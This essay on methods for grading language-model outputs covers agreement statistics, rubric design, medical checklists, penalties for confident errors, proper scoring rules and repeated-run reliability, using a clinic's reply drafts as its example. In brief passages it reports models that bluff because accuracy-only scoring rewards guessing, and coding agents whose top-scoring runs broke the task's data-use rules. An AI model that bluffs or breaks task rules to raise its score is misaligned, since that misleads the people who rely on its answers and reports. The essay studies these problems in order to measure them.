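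In other tests the merged categories matter more. *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) measured how often persuasive prompts in Indian languages get harmful answers out of language models. A model judge scored each answer from 1, for a clear refusal, to 5, and only a 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. In Punjabi, attacks succeeded about equally often against Gemma3-4B (64%) and Llama-3.1-8B (65%). But Gemma refused outright in 20% of cases and gave partial help with the harmful request in 10%, while Llama refused outright in only 3% and gave partial help in 25%. The yes/no figure alone would make the two models look equally safe. On samples of 100 answers per language, the judge's success rates were 4 to 8 points higher than those of human annotators. These rates are fairly close, but they don't show that the judge and annotators agreed on individual answers, since opposite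 mistakes cancel out in a rate.

Kappa can also understate agreement on a scale with ordered levels. In its basic form it treats 3 against 4 as just as bad as 1 against 5. Suppose two doctors score the same 100 drafts from 1 to 5, and each doctor gives every score 20 times. They agree on 60 drafts and differ by one point on the other 40, spread evenly over the four neighbouring pairs (1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on). Weighted versions of kappa give partial credit for near misses. The same scores then produce four different values:

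| How the doctors' scores are compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Five levels, every disagreement counts the same | 0.50 |
| Five levels, penalty grows with the distance | 0.75 |
| Five levels, penalty grows with the square of the distance | 0.90 |
| Two levels, with 4 and 5 as a pass | 0.79 |

Someone who compared only the first and last rows would conclude that pass/fail labels are far more reliable, although neither doctor changed any scores. The correction is sometimes smaller. *IndicSafe* (2026), a different safety test for South Asian languages, has a model judge and human annotators label outputs as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Partial credit for near misses raised kappa only from 0.64 to 0.67, so most of the disagreements must not have been near misses.

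Husain's claim about sample size is the hardest to defend. Scores from 1 to 5 vary more in raw points than zeros and ones, but the difference between two tools is also larger. As calculated earlier, if grading is error-free, it takes at least 157 yes-or-no verdicts to match 100 scores. Husain would be right if making graders choose yes or no removed most of their inconsistency. That may happen with some vague scales, but Sharma's comparison didn't test it.

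The objection to the middle of the scale is stronger. A 3 on a five-point scale can mean "average", "I'm not sure" or "good in parts". But a doctor who has to answer yes or no about a borderline draft is just as unsure, and the rating no longer shows it. A four-point scale would remove the middle and keep the other distinctions.

In practice the two sides are closer than they sound. A reply that includes four of five expected facts scores 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, and PaperBench combines individual yes/no verdicts into a percentage. Husain objects only to a person choosing the number directly. The remaining disagreement is over whether a formula or the grader should combine the parts. A formula is consistent but treats every missing fact the same unless someone sets weights, while a grader may notice that the missing fact is the only one that matters.

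### How long a scale should be

Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six language models score 150 items, such as chatbot answers, summaries and possibly toxic statements, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items rather than from who graded them. The ICC between the students' average and the models' average was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

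This is weak evidence for short scales. The 0–10 scale did worst, but if having fewer points helped, the 0–100 scale should have. The graders could also use fractions, so a grader scoring out of 5 could give 3.7. The experiment therefore compared numerical ranges rather than numbers of levels, and it had no yes/no condition. The best range was 0–10 for chatbot answers but 0–100 for judging how similar two sentences are, though with only 25 items per task, some of this difference may be chance.

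A model judge doesn't simply rescale its scores in proportion when the range changes. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores from the three ranges to a common scale and compared them. Agreement averaged around 0.94 for sentence similarity, but for summaries it was only about 0.60 for one small model, Mistral 7B. An evaluator who switches from 0–5 to 0–100 halfway through a project therefore can't assume that a 4 on the old scale equals an 80 on the new one.

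### One rubric or many criteria

Dev and colleagues compared an overall judgement with a set of smaller ones more directly. In the single-rubric condition, a model judge received the whole rubric, with a description of each score, and returned one number. In a second condition, another model first turned the rubric into a tree of criteria, and software chose the weights that worked best on artificial examples. In a third, the judge gave a yes or a no on one required item at a time and the program added up the results. The researchers measured the average distance from human scores as a share of the scale. The table averages their results over the five judges they tested:

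| Task | Single rubric | Split criteria |
|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13% | 16% (tree) |
| Responses to harmful requests | 12% | 26% (tree) |
| DNA-ordering tasks by AI agents | 6% | 9% (list) |
| Biology questions | 17% | 15% (list) |

The single rubric beat the tree for every judge on both tasks where the two were compared, though by only 0.2 points for GPT-4.1 on the essays. The list did better on the biology questions mainly because it helped the weaker judges. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26% to 16%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 12% to 14%. The biology questions had up to 22 required items each, so this makes sense if smaller models lose track of long lists.

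The human graders had given each essay one overall mark from 1 to 6, so it isn't surprising that the judges predicted those marks best when they also gave one overall mark. This result therefore doesn't show that trees measure quality badly. On the biology questions, where the experts worked from lists of required items, the list did comparatively well. The judges are also old (the newest is GPT-4.1), and a current model might handle a tree better.

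The tree may have done poorly more because a model wrote its criteria than because of its shape. The human who reviewed the criteria changed nothing. Sharma and colleagues found that when a model rewrote and expanded their experts' criteria, agreement between judges and people fell by 15 to 22 points. Adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement by 1 to 4 points. When the RAND researchers asked a model to make their rubrics more detailed, every judge's error on responses to harmful requests rose to 44% or more. A tree carefully written by people, like PaperBench's, might do much better, but neither study tested one against a single overall rating.

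Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found that detailed grading criteria added very little once a judge could see a correct answer. Language models answered twelve questions from Taiwanese national exams, and six fairly cheap model judges graded the answers in three ways. With the full rubric, which included the official answer where the exam board had published one, agreement among the judges was 0.880 (again an ICC). With only the official answer, agreement was 0.888, although the judges' scores for the same answer spread slightly further apart. With neither the criteria nor the official answer, agreement fell to 0.628, and the judges became more generous by about 7% of full marks.

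That is more useful to exam boards than to clinics, because a patient's message has no official answer. Three of Lin's twelve questions, all essays, had none either. The judges gave the six models' essays almost the same marks with or without a rubric. The experiment can't show whether criteria help with this kind of writing, where they ought to matter most. No person marked the answers, so the judges may also have agreed on the wrong scores.

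Lin also reports an ICC of only 0.466 on six other questions, for which the exam boards had published no criteria, compared with about 0.95 on the twelve that had detailed ones. But the judges' scores for any one answer were about equally far apart in both groups. The ICC was lower on the six questions because the judges gave all the answers much the same mark, which left little real variation for the ICC to measure. Graders who look reliable on a mixed set of outputs can therefore look unreliable on a set of similar ones.

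### Checklists and overall ratings in medical exams

Medical schools have argued about this choice for decades. In their practical exams, an examiner watches a student perform a task and either ticks off a checklist or gives an overall judgement, called a global rating. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* sets out the usual positions: checklists make marking more objective but often miss why a student did badly, while global ratings cover the whole performance but leave more room for bias.

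The results depend heavily on the task. *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing* reports an ICC of 0.99 between observers for a 22-item list on scrubbing, gowning and gloving. Each step is visible and has a correct form, so observers have little room to disagree. The participants also ranged from novices to experts, which raises the ICC for the reason Lin gives. Two items, the left and right glove, had to be dropped from one part of the analysis because every participant had done them. Observers agree perfectly on such items but learn nothing about how participants differ.

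*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* compared a checklist, a nine-item scale of broader competencies and a global rating on 144 performances, and found that the checklist had poor reliability. Checklist scores correlated only weakly with the global rating (0.19), while scores on the competency scale correlated strongly with it (0.85). The global rating also correlated more strongly with a written knowledge test (0.27) than the checklist did (0.14).

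Unreliable scores can't correlate strongly with anything, so the 0.19 doesn't prove that the two methods measure different things. If the checklist's reliability were 0.3 and the global rating's 0.8, the correlation would be at most about 0.49 even if both measured exactly the same skill. The 0.85 may be too high. If the same examiner filled in both scales, a good first impression could have raised both scores. The knowledge test is fairer evidence because it doesn't depend on the examiner's impression, and the global rating's advantage on that measure was modest.

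*Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* found the opposite in a study of 45 physicians performing heart ultrasound scans. The checklist was more reliable than the global rating, though both could tell experts from beginners. The paper attributes this to its checklist having five levels for each item, while most checklists have only yes or no. If that is right, the result supports splitting a task into parts but counts against making each part binary. The checklist also gave the physicians separate feedback on each part of the scan. However, the global rating was quicker, so a hospital could use it to assess more cases with more examiners in the same time, which would make the average more reliable.

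Checking whether one of the clinic's draft replies gives a phone number is as easy as checking whether someone scrubbing has put on a glove, and a yes or no is enough. As with emergency care, it is harder to write a checklist for whether the draft would make a worried patient ring that number, and a doctor's overall rating will probably capture this better.

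## Scoring stated confidence and abstention

A doctor marking a model's draft with a rubric gives a lucky guess the same points as a well-grounded answer. The clinic wants to tell them apart because a model that guesses will get some other patients' messages wrong. The clinic can either give the model credit for abstaining (declining to answer) or ask for a probability with each answer and score that.

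### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary tests encourage models to bluff. A right answer earns 1 point, while an error and "I don't know" both earn 0. If the model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing raises the expected score whenever $p$ is above zero. A random guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average. Developers choose their training methods and models partly by such scores, so they end up with models that guess.

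The argument is arithmetic up to its last step, the role of developers, which is an empirical claim with more mixed evidence. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong. It still has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often abstains and makes far fewer errors. Accuracy ranks the wrong model higher, but OpenAI released GPT-5-mini anyway, so developers can resist the pressure to maximize accuracy.

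Training the same model under two scoring rules is a more direct test. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, describe an early experiment with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. Some copies learned from a 0/1 reward and others from a reward that penalized errors. On trivia questions scored with a penalty for errors, the copies trained on the 0/1 reward averaged −0.13 points per question, worse than answering nothing, while the others averaged +0.03. This supports the claim that a model trained on a binary reward learns to guess. It is weaker evidence about what happens when developers only use benchmarks to choose between finished models.

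Of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed, only WildBench gives any credit for uncertainty. The other nine include the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. In WildBench, a model judge scores replies to real users from 1 to 10. But the rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so an invented answer may still score higher than "I don't know".

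### Charging for errors

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold $t$, tell the model what it is, and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. A right answer still earns 1 and an abstention 0. Answering then pays on average if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-t$ leaves $p - t > 0$, so the model gains by answering only when its chance of being right is above $t$. With $t = 0.75$ an error costs 3 points, and with $t = 0.9$ it costs 9. (The 2025 paper prints the first penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

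| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, t = 0.75 | Expected score, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Exams for people have long used such penalties, including India's engineering entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. AI researchers have used them too, but mostly without telling the model. The newer part of the proposal is to state the rule in the prompts of well-known benchmarks rather than in special hallucination tests that few people look at.

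Kalai and colleagues tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models from 2025. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. The table shows the check's effect when the prompt mentioned no scoring rule. The share of wrong answers follows from the scores they report.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
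|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, although it removed about two thirds of the errors for three of them. With a penalty of 1 (last column), the check raised every model's score. The penalty therefore changes whether the check counts as an improvement, even if the prompt doesn't mention the penalty. Stating the rule in the prompt has a separate benefit, because models can adapt to it. Without the check, GPT-5's score with a penalty of 1 rose from 5 to 18 when the prompt stated the rule, and Grok 4's rose from 2 to 22.

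But the models didn't adapt enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by abstaining every time.

Some evaluators already use a penalty of 1. Kalai and colleagues cite a recent metric, the "net score", which gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. This sets $t$ at 50%, which they consider better than the usual 0% but not right for every use. For example, 50% would be far too low for advice about blood thinners.

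Penalties also increase the effect of grading mistakes on scores. At $t = 0.9$, a grader that rejects a right answer lowers the score for that answer by 10 points, from 1 to $-9$. If this happens to 5% of answers, a model that is always right averages 0.5 instead of 1, so a penalty of 9 is too large for a test with noisy grading. In an audit of 150 responses, Terven and colleagues found 40 correct answers that their automatic grader had marked wrong because the wording didn't match the reference. They chose the sample to cover different kinds of cases, so 40 in 150 isn't an estimate of the overall rate.

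### Who sets the threshold

The choice of $t$ can determine which model scores higher. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 80 right, while another answers 60 and gets 57 right. The first model leads by 80 points to 57 with no penalty for wrong answers, and by 60 to 54 with a penalty of 1 point each. With a penalty of 3, the second model leads by 48 to 20. The ranking changes when $t$ is about 58%, and the data don't determine whether $t$ should be above or below that value.

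Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty depends on the harm an error would do, which varies with the question and the user. They argue that stating a threshold makes the grading fair even if the number is arbitrary, because a good model can adjust to any threshold and score highest at every one. An evaluator can run the same questions at several thresholds and check that the model abstains more as the threshold rises. This approach is reasonable for a public benchmark, but it works less well for predicting behaviour in use because people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues concede in the *Nature* version.

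A clinic is better placed to set the penalty for wrong answers than a benchmark's designers are, because it knows what its replies are for. If it thinks a wrong reply about medicines does as much harm as 19 right ones do good, the penalty is 19 and the confidence threshold $t$ is 19/20, or 95%. For questions about opening hours, it might accept 60%. It can put both thresholds in the model's instructions, but agreeing on the penalty is difficult.

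The simplest way to score a long reply, which Kalai and colleagues use in their analysis, is to count it as an error if it contains any falsehood. Suppose a reply makes ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. The whole reply has only about a 60% chance of containing no errors, so at $t = 0.75$ the model should abstain, although nearly all of what it would have said is true. Scoring each claim separately is better, because the model can then leave out a low-confidence claim and keep the rest. But a reply that omits the signs of bleeding because the model had low confidence in them then loses no points, unless a rubric also gives points for including them.

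"I don't know" is also only one way to express doubt. A model that can't give an exact date of birth may still be able to narrow it to the autumn, and a model that can't answer a patient safely may be able to respond with a question about which tablets he takes. A scheme that scores answers only as right, wrong or abstained gives no credit for either response.

### Scoring probabilities

Asking for a probability with every answer avoids fixing a threshold in advance. The evaluator then needs a score that a model can't improve by exaggerating or by false modesty. Let $q$ be the stated probability that the answer is right, and let $a$ be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The two most common scores, both of which are better when lower, are

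$$\text{Brier score} = (q-a)^2$$

$$\text{Logarithmic score} = -a\ln q-(1-a)\ln(1-q)$$

To see that the Brier score rewards honesty, suppose the true chance of being right is $p$. The answer is right with probability $p$, which costs $(1-q)^2$, and wrong with probability $1-p$, which costs $q^2$. The expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is zero only when $q = p$, so any other value of $q$ makes the expected score worse. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule.

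Some plausible scores are improper. If the evaluator used the plain distance between $q$ and $a$ as the penalty, a model with a 70% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.42 if it stated 70% and 0.30 if it stated 100%.

Of the two proper scores, the logarithmic score penalizes confident errors more heavily. The Brier score for a single answer can't exceed 1. The logarithmic score for a wrong answer is 1.2 if the model stated 70%, 6.9 if it stated 99.9%, and infinite if it stated 100%, so one confident error can ruin a model's average. That may be appropriate where false certainty is dangerous, but a grader can do the same damage by mistakenly marking one confident, correct answer wrong.

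The Brier score doesn't remove the choice of threshold either. Suppose the clinic shows an answer only if its stated probability is above $t$, and gives it $1-t$ points if it is right and $-t$ if it is wrong, which is the earlier rule multiplied by $1-t$. Averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1, the answer earns $aq - q^2/2$, and since $a$ is either 0 or 1,

$$(q-a)^2 = a - 2\left(aq-\tfrac{q^2}{2}\right)$$

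For models with the same accuracy, the Brier score therefore gives the same ranking as the average score over all thresholds. That average gives a threshold of 10% the same weight as one of 90%, so a clinic that would never send a reply with less than a 90% chance of being right should look at results for high thresholds instead.

### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right, so binary grading gives them all the same score. The first states 100% confidence in every answer, and the second always states 70%. The third states 90% on 70 questions, of which it gets 63 right, and 23% on the other 30, of which it gets 7 right.

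To see where their Brier scores differ, group the answers by stated probability. Let group $k$ have $n_k$ of the $N$ answers, with stated probability $q_k$ and a share $o_k$ that are right, and let $o$ be the share right overall. Applying the identity from the proof within each group and adding up gives

$$\text{Brier}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(q_k-o_k)^2+o(1-o)-\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-o)^2$$

The first sum is the calibration error, the gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The middle term depends only on accuracy and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three models. The last sum measures discrimination, which is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Better discrimination lowers the score.

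| Stated probability | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Points at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.30 | infinite | −20 |
| Always 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 90% or 23% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 42 |

The last column assumes that each model answers only when its stated probability is above 75%. The model that always states 70% is perfectly calibrated, but it never answers. Its stated probability is the same for every reply, so the clinic can't use it to decide which replies to trust.

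Calibration error is a poor measure on its own. Humanity's Last Exam reports it next to accuracy, and most models had calibration errors above 70% when Kalai and colleagues looked in 2025. They object that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that gave only false answers, each with a stated confidence of 0%, would have no calibration error.

Good calibration on average can also hide overconfidence where it matters most. Of the 70 answers to which the best of the three models assigned 90%, 50 might be about appointments and other routine matters, with 49 right, and 20 about medicines, with 14 right. Overall, 63 of the 70 would be right, exactly the stated 90%. But only 70% of the medicine answers would be right, and at $t = 0.75$ they would lose 4 points in total, while the routine answers would gain 46.

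Checking calibration separately for the dangerous cases fixes this, but it requires more such cases than a general test usually contains. With 14 right out of 20, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 90%, so the clinic couldn't be sure the model was overconfident. With 140 right out of 200, it would run from 64% to 76%.

### Training with a Brier term

If binary rewards teach models to guess, a reward that includes the Brier score might teach them to be honest about their confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested this with a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes an answer and a probability, and its reward is

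$$a-(q-a)^2$$

An honest model expects a reward of $p - p(1-p)$, which is $p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The first term is essential because, with the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0%. Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score can also reward deliberately wrong answers. A model with a 50% chance of being right would expect 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0% earns 0.

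The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training that rewards only correct answers. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, with answers grouped into ten confidence bands.

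| Test | Training | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Ordinary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Six other datasets | Ordinary | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Six other datasets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The results for ordinary training fit the guessing argument well. In both rows, the Brier score and the calibration error equal the error rate, as they would if the model stated 100% confidence every time. Ordinary training also made calibration worse on the six other datasets, where the model's calibration error was 0.40 before this training.

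RLCR removed most of the false certainty with almost no loss of accuracy. It did less to make the model's stated confidence differ between right and wrong answers. On HotpotQA, a model that is right 62.1% of the time and always states 62.1% would have a Brier score of about 0.235, and RLCR's 0.21 is only slightly better. Most of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.21 therefore corresponds to the difference between the first two models in the previous table rather than the last two.

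The reward seems to matter more than the instructions. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a probability reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Training a second model to predict whether the first was right did nearly as well as RLCR, with errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on unfamiliar datasets, but it requires running two large models. RLCR's error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large, and on some of them the model's probabilities for mutually exclusive answers added up to more than 100%.

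### Whether models act on their confidence

A model's stated probabilities can be accurate without affecting whether it answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' confidence is linked to abstention. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two other models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, and measured confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to the options. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second about ten times as strongly as the other factors they tested, such as how easily a search could find the relevant facts.

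To test whether confidence affects abstention, they changed Gemma's internal activity while it was answering. They took the average difference in activity between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then added it to or subtracted it from the activity on new questions. Gemma abstained less often when they raised its confidence and more often when they lowered it.

The result is a little less surprising than it sounds, because the signal the researchers added may have contained some inclination to answer as well as confidence in the answer. They chose the 50 questions by ranking them on how much more probable the model's best answer was than the option to abstain. They also tested only one model this way, and they left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions. So the study shows only that some models use their confidence to decide when to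 abstain.

The models' stated confidence helped predict when they would abstain, beyond what their answer probabilities predicted, but it was a worse guide than those probabilities to whether an answer was right. A model can therefore act on its confidence and still abstain on the wrong questions, which matters for the clinic's plan to ask for probabilities.

### Learning when to abstain

Terven and colleagues compared two ways of getting Qwen3-14B to abstain on the right questions, using thresholds of 65% and 85%. They either trained the model itself to answer or abstain, or left it unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide whether to show each answer. Their baseline was a filter that needed little compute. It prompted the original model to judge whether its answer was true, adjusted the resulting probability using 500 practice questions, and showed the answer only if that probability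 cleared the threshold.

On 2,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, the selector showed answers to 30.9% of questions on average, compared with 20.2% for the filter, and the share of shown answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. None of the four variants of training the model itself was consistently better than the others, and none matched the filter's average score. This may be a limit of the particular training method, which learns by comparing several responses to the same question. If all of them are answers, the penalty for answering is the same for each and cancels out. The training was also short, and the study covers one model.

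Neither approach worked on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. Answers the filter rated above 65% were right only 37% of the time, because its adjustment had been tuned only on TriviaQA questions. The selector did better but still scored slightly below zero, so always abstaining would have beaten it. After people corrected some of the automatic grades, the selector's score was too close to zero to tell whether it was better than always abstaining. A clinic that tunes its threshold on simulated messages runs the same risk with real patients' messages.

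The filter can also abstain too often. At the 85% threshold, it answered only 2 of the 2,000 trivia questions. Both answers were right, so its error rate was 0%, but it was almost useless. At the same threshold, the selector answered 20.9% of the questions and got 11.3% of those wrong, but earned a higher score. An error rate among answered questions therefore means little without the share of questions answered.

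Even the penalty score treats abstention as free, which it isn't if a doctor has to write the reply instead. If each abstention costs $c$ points and each error costs $L$, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above

$$\frac{L-c}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong reply and none for abstaining, the threshold for replying is 75%. If the clinic deducts half a point for each abstention to account for the doctor's time, the threshold falls to 62.5%. The clinic could also have a person check the drafts with doubtful probabilities. A wrong draft would then do less harm than a wrong reply, which would lower the threshold further.

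## Success rates over repeated runs

The clinic can also submit the same message many times and grade every reply, rather than rely on the model's stated confidence. The long-run share of successful replies is the task's success probability, $\theta$. A single pass or fail is weak evidence about $\theta$, since a task with $\theta = 0.5$ is equally likely to pass or fail on the first run.

### Why the same task passes and then fails

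A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally picks each one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, but repeated runs can still differ because servers round numbers slightly differently depending on their hardware and how many other requests they are handling. These rounding differences can change which token is most probable. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so one changed token can lead to a different answer.

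Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much pass rates vary between identical runs, using 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two scaffolds (programs that let a model use tools) and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature 0 didn't reduce this variation, and with one scaffold it cut the average pass rate of the model DeepSWE-preview from 31.4% to 20.4%. A two-point lead based on one run of each model is therefore weak evidence that the leading model is better.

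Unclear instructions are another cause, because an agent may interpret them differently each time. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied this on OSWorld, a test of whether agents can operate a desktop computer. After they rewrote the instructions to spell out what counted as success, the share of tasks that an agent using GPT-5 solved in all three of its runs rose from 45% to 58%. They took the missing details from the grading scripts, so part of the original inconsistency probably arose because the test didn't specify which of several reasonable results the grader would accept.

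### At least once or every time

If runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ runs and the chance of success in all $k$ are

$$1-(1-\theta)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta^k$$

Evaluators call the first pass@k and the second pass^k. With eight runs they give very different pictures of the same system:

| Success probability θ | At least one success in 8 | Success in all 8 |
|---|---|---|
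| 0.50 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.80 | over 99.99% | 17% |
| 0.95 | over 99.99% | 66% |
| 0.99 | over 99.99% | 92% |

The middle column suits a programmer who can request eight versions of a bug fix and reliably find one that works. The last column suits a tool that answers patients unattended, where eight people who ask the same question each need a correct answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, arguing that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it acts alone.

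Retries only help if someone can recognise the good result. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 identical runs for each of six agent-model pairings. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on data use, including the seven with the highest scores, so a team that kept the best score would often have kept a run that broke the rules. With such runs rejected, keeping the best of three attempts reliably gave a better program than a single attempt.

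However, three runs were far too few to show which pairing was better. Scores within a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the averages of all six pairings were within 0.0095 of each other. Comparing two pairings on three runs each put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

To estimate the two measures from $m$ runs of a task with $c$ successes, evaluators count how many of the possible selections of $k$ runs would qualify:

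$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

With 8 successes in 10 runs, for example, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 62%. Evaluators then average the results over tasks. They can't put the average success rate into the simpler formulas instead, because success rates differ between tasks. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks per run with its own scaffold. If every task had $\theta = 0.344$, the model would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five runs and 0.5% every time. Bjarnason and colleagues found that it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time, so it must solve some tasks nearly always and others almost never.

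Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, one always on the same tasks and the other on different tasks each run. A clinic can have a doctor handle the tasks a model is known to fail, but only if those tasks stay the same from run to run.

### How consistent current agents are

The GPT-5 agent that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested solved about 78% of OSWorld tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. On the other 42% it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. They also ran three agents three times each with the original instructions:

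| Agent's model | Average success | Success in all 3 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 45% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 51% | 36% |

Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the chance that a success will be followed by two more on the same task. This is about 87% for Claude, 79% for GPT-5 and 70% for Kimi. One successful demonstration is fairly good evidence that a model can repeat the task, but not good enough to justify leaving it unattended.

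Rabanser and colleagues cover newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran 15 models five times per task on GAIA, a test of general assistance such as web research, and on a simulated airline's customer service. For each task with a share $\hat p$ of successful runs, they calculated

$$(2\hat p-1)^2$$

This score is 1 if all five runs have the same result, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It measures only consistency, so an agent that always fails also gets 1. They found low consistency in all the models, and even the newest didn't reliably improve on both tests. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger ones have more ways to attempt a task.

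The researchers excluded 24 airline tasks that contained errors, leaving only 26, so a few borderline tasks can shift a model's score. They also used one scaffold per test. A more general objection is that consistency will come automatically as models improve, because a model that is always right is always consistent. The researchers accept this but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. The OSWorld figures give the objection some support, since the most accurate agent was also the most likely to repeat a success.

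Graded scores vary between runs too. In an expense reimbursement task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. Another model, Doubao, scored 0.10 on all three of its runs. A rubric can show how far each attempt got, but the clinic still needs several attempts to know what to expect.

### Estimating a success rate from ten runs

Suppose 8 of 10 replies to the ibuprofen message are right. The obvious estimate of $\theta$ is 0.8, but several other values could easily have produced the same result. A Bayesian estimate weighs every possible value. It starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each value was before the test. A uniform prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible.

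For a given $\theta$, the probability of 8 passes and 2 failures is proportional to $\theta^8(1-\theta)^2$. Multiplying this by the prior and rescaling so that the total probability is 1 gives the posterior, the distribution of $\theta$ after the test:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{8 of 10}) = 495\,\theta^8(1-\theta)^2$$

The posterior mean is $(8+1)/(10+2) = 0.75$, as if the clinic had seen one extra pass and one extra failure. Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves a 95% interval from about 0.48 to 0.94. Raising both ends to the eighth power gives an interval of about 0.3% to 61% for the probability that eight further runs all succeed. Ten runs are therefore almost useless for judging whether the tool can answer eight patients in a row correctly.

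The Bayesian method is most useful when every run succeeds. After 10 passes in 10 runs, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which would imply that the tool never fails. The Bayesian method gives a mean success rate of 0.92, with an interval from 0.72 to just under 1.

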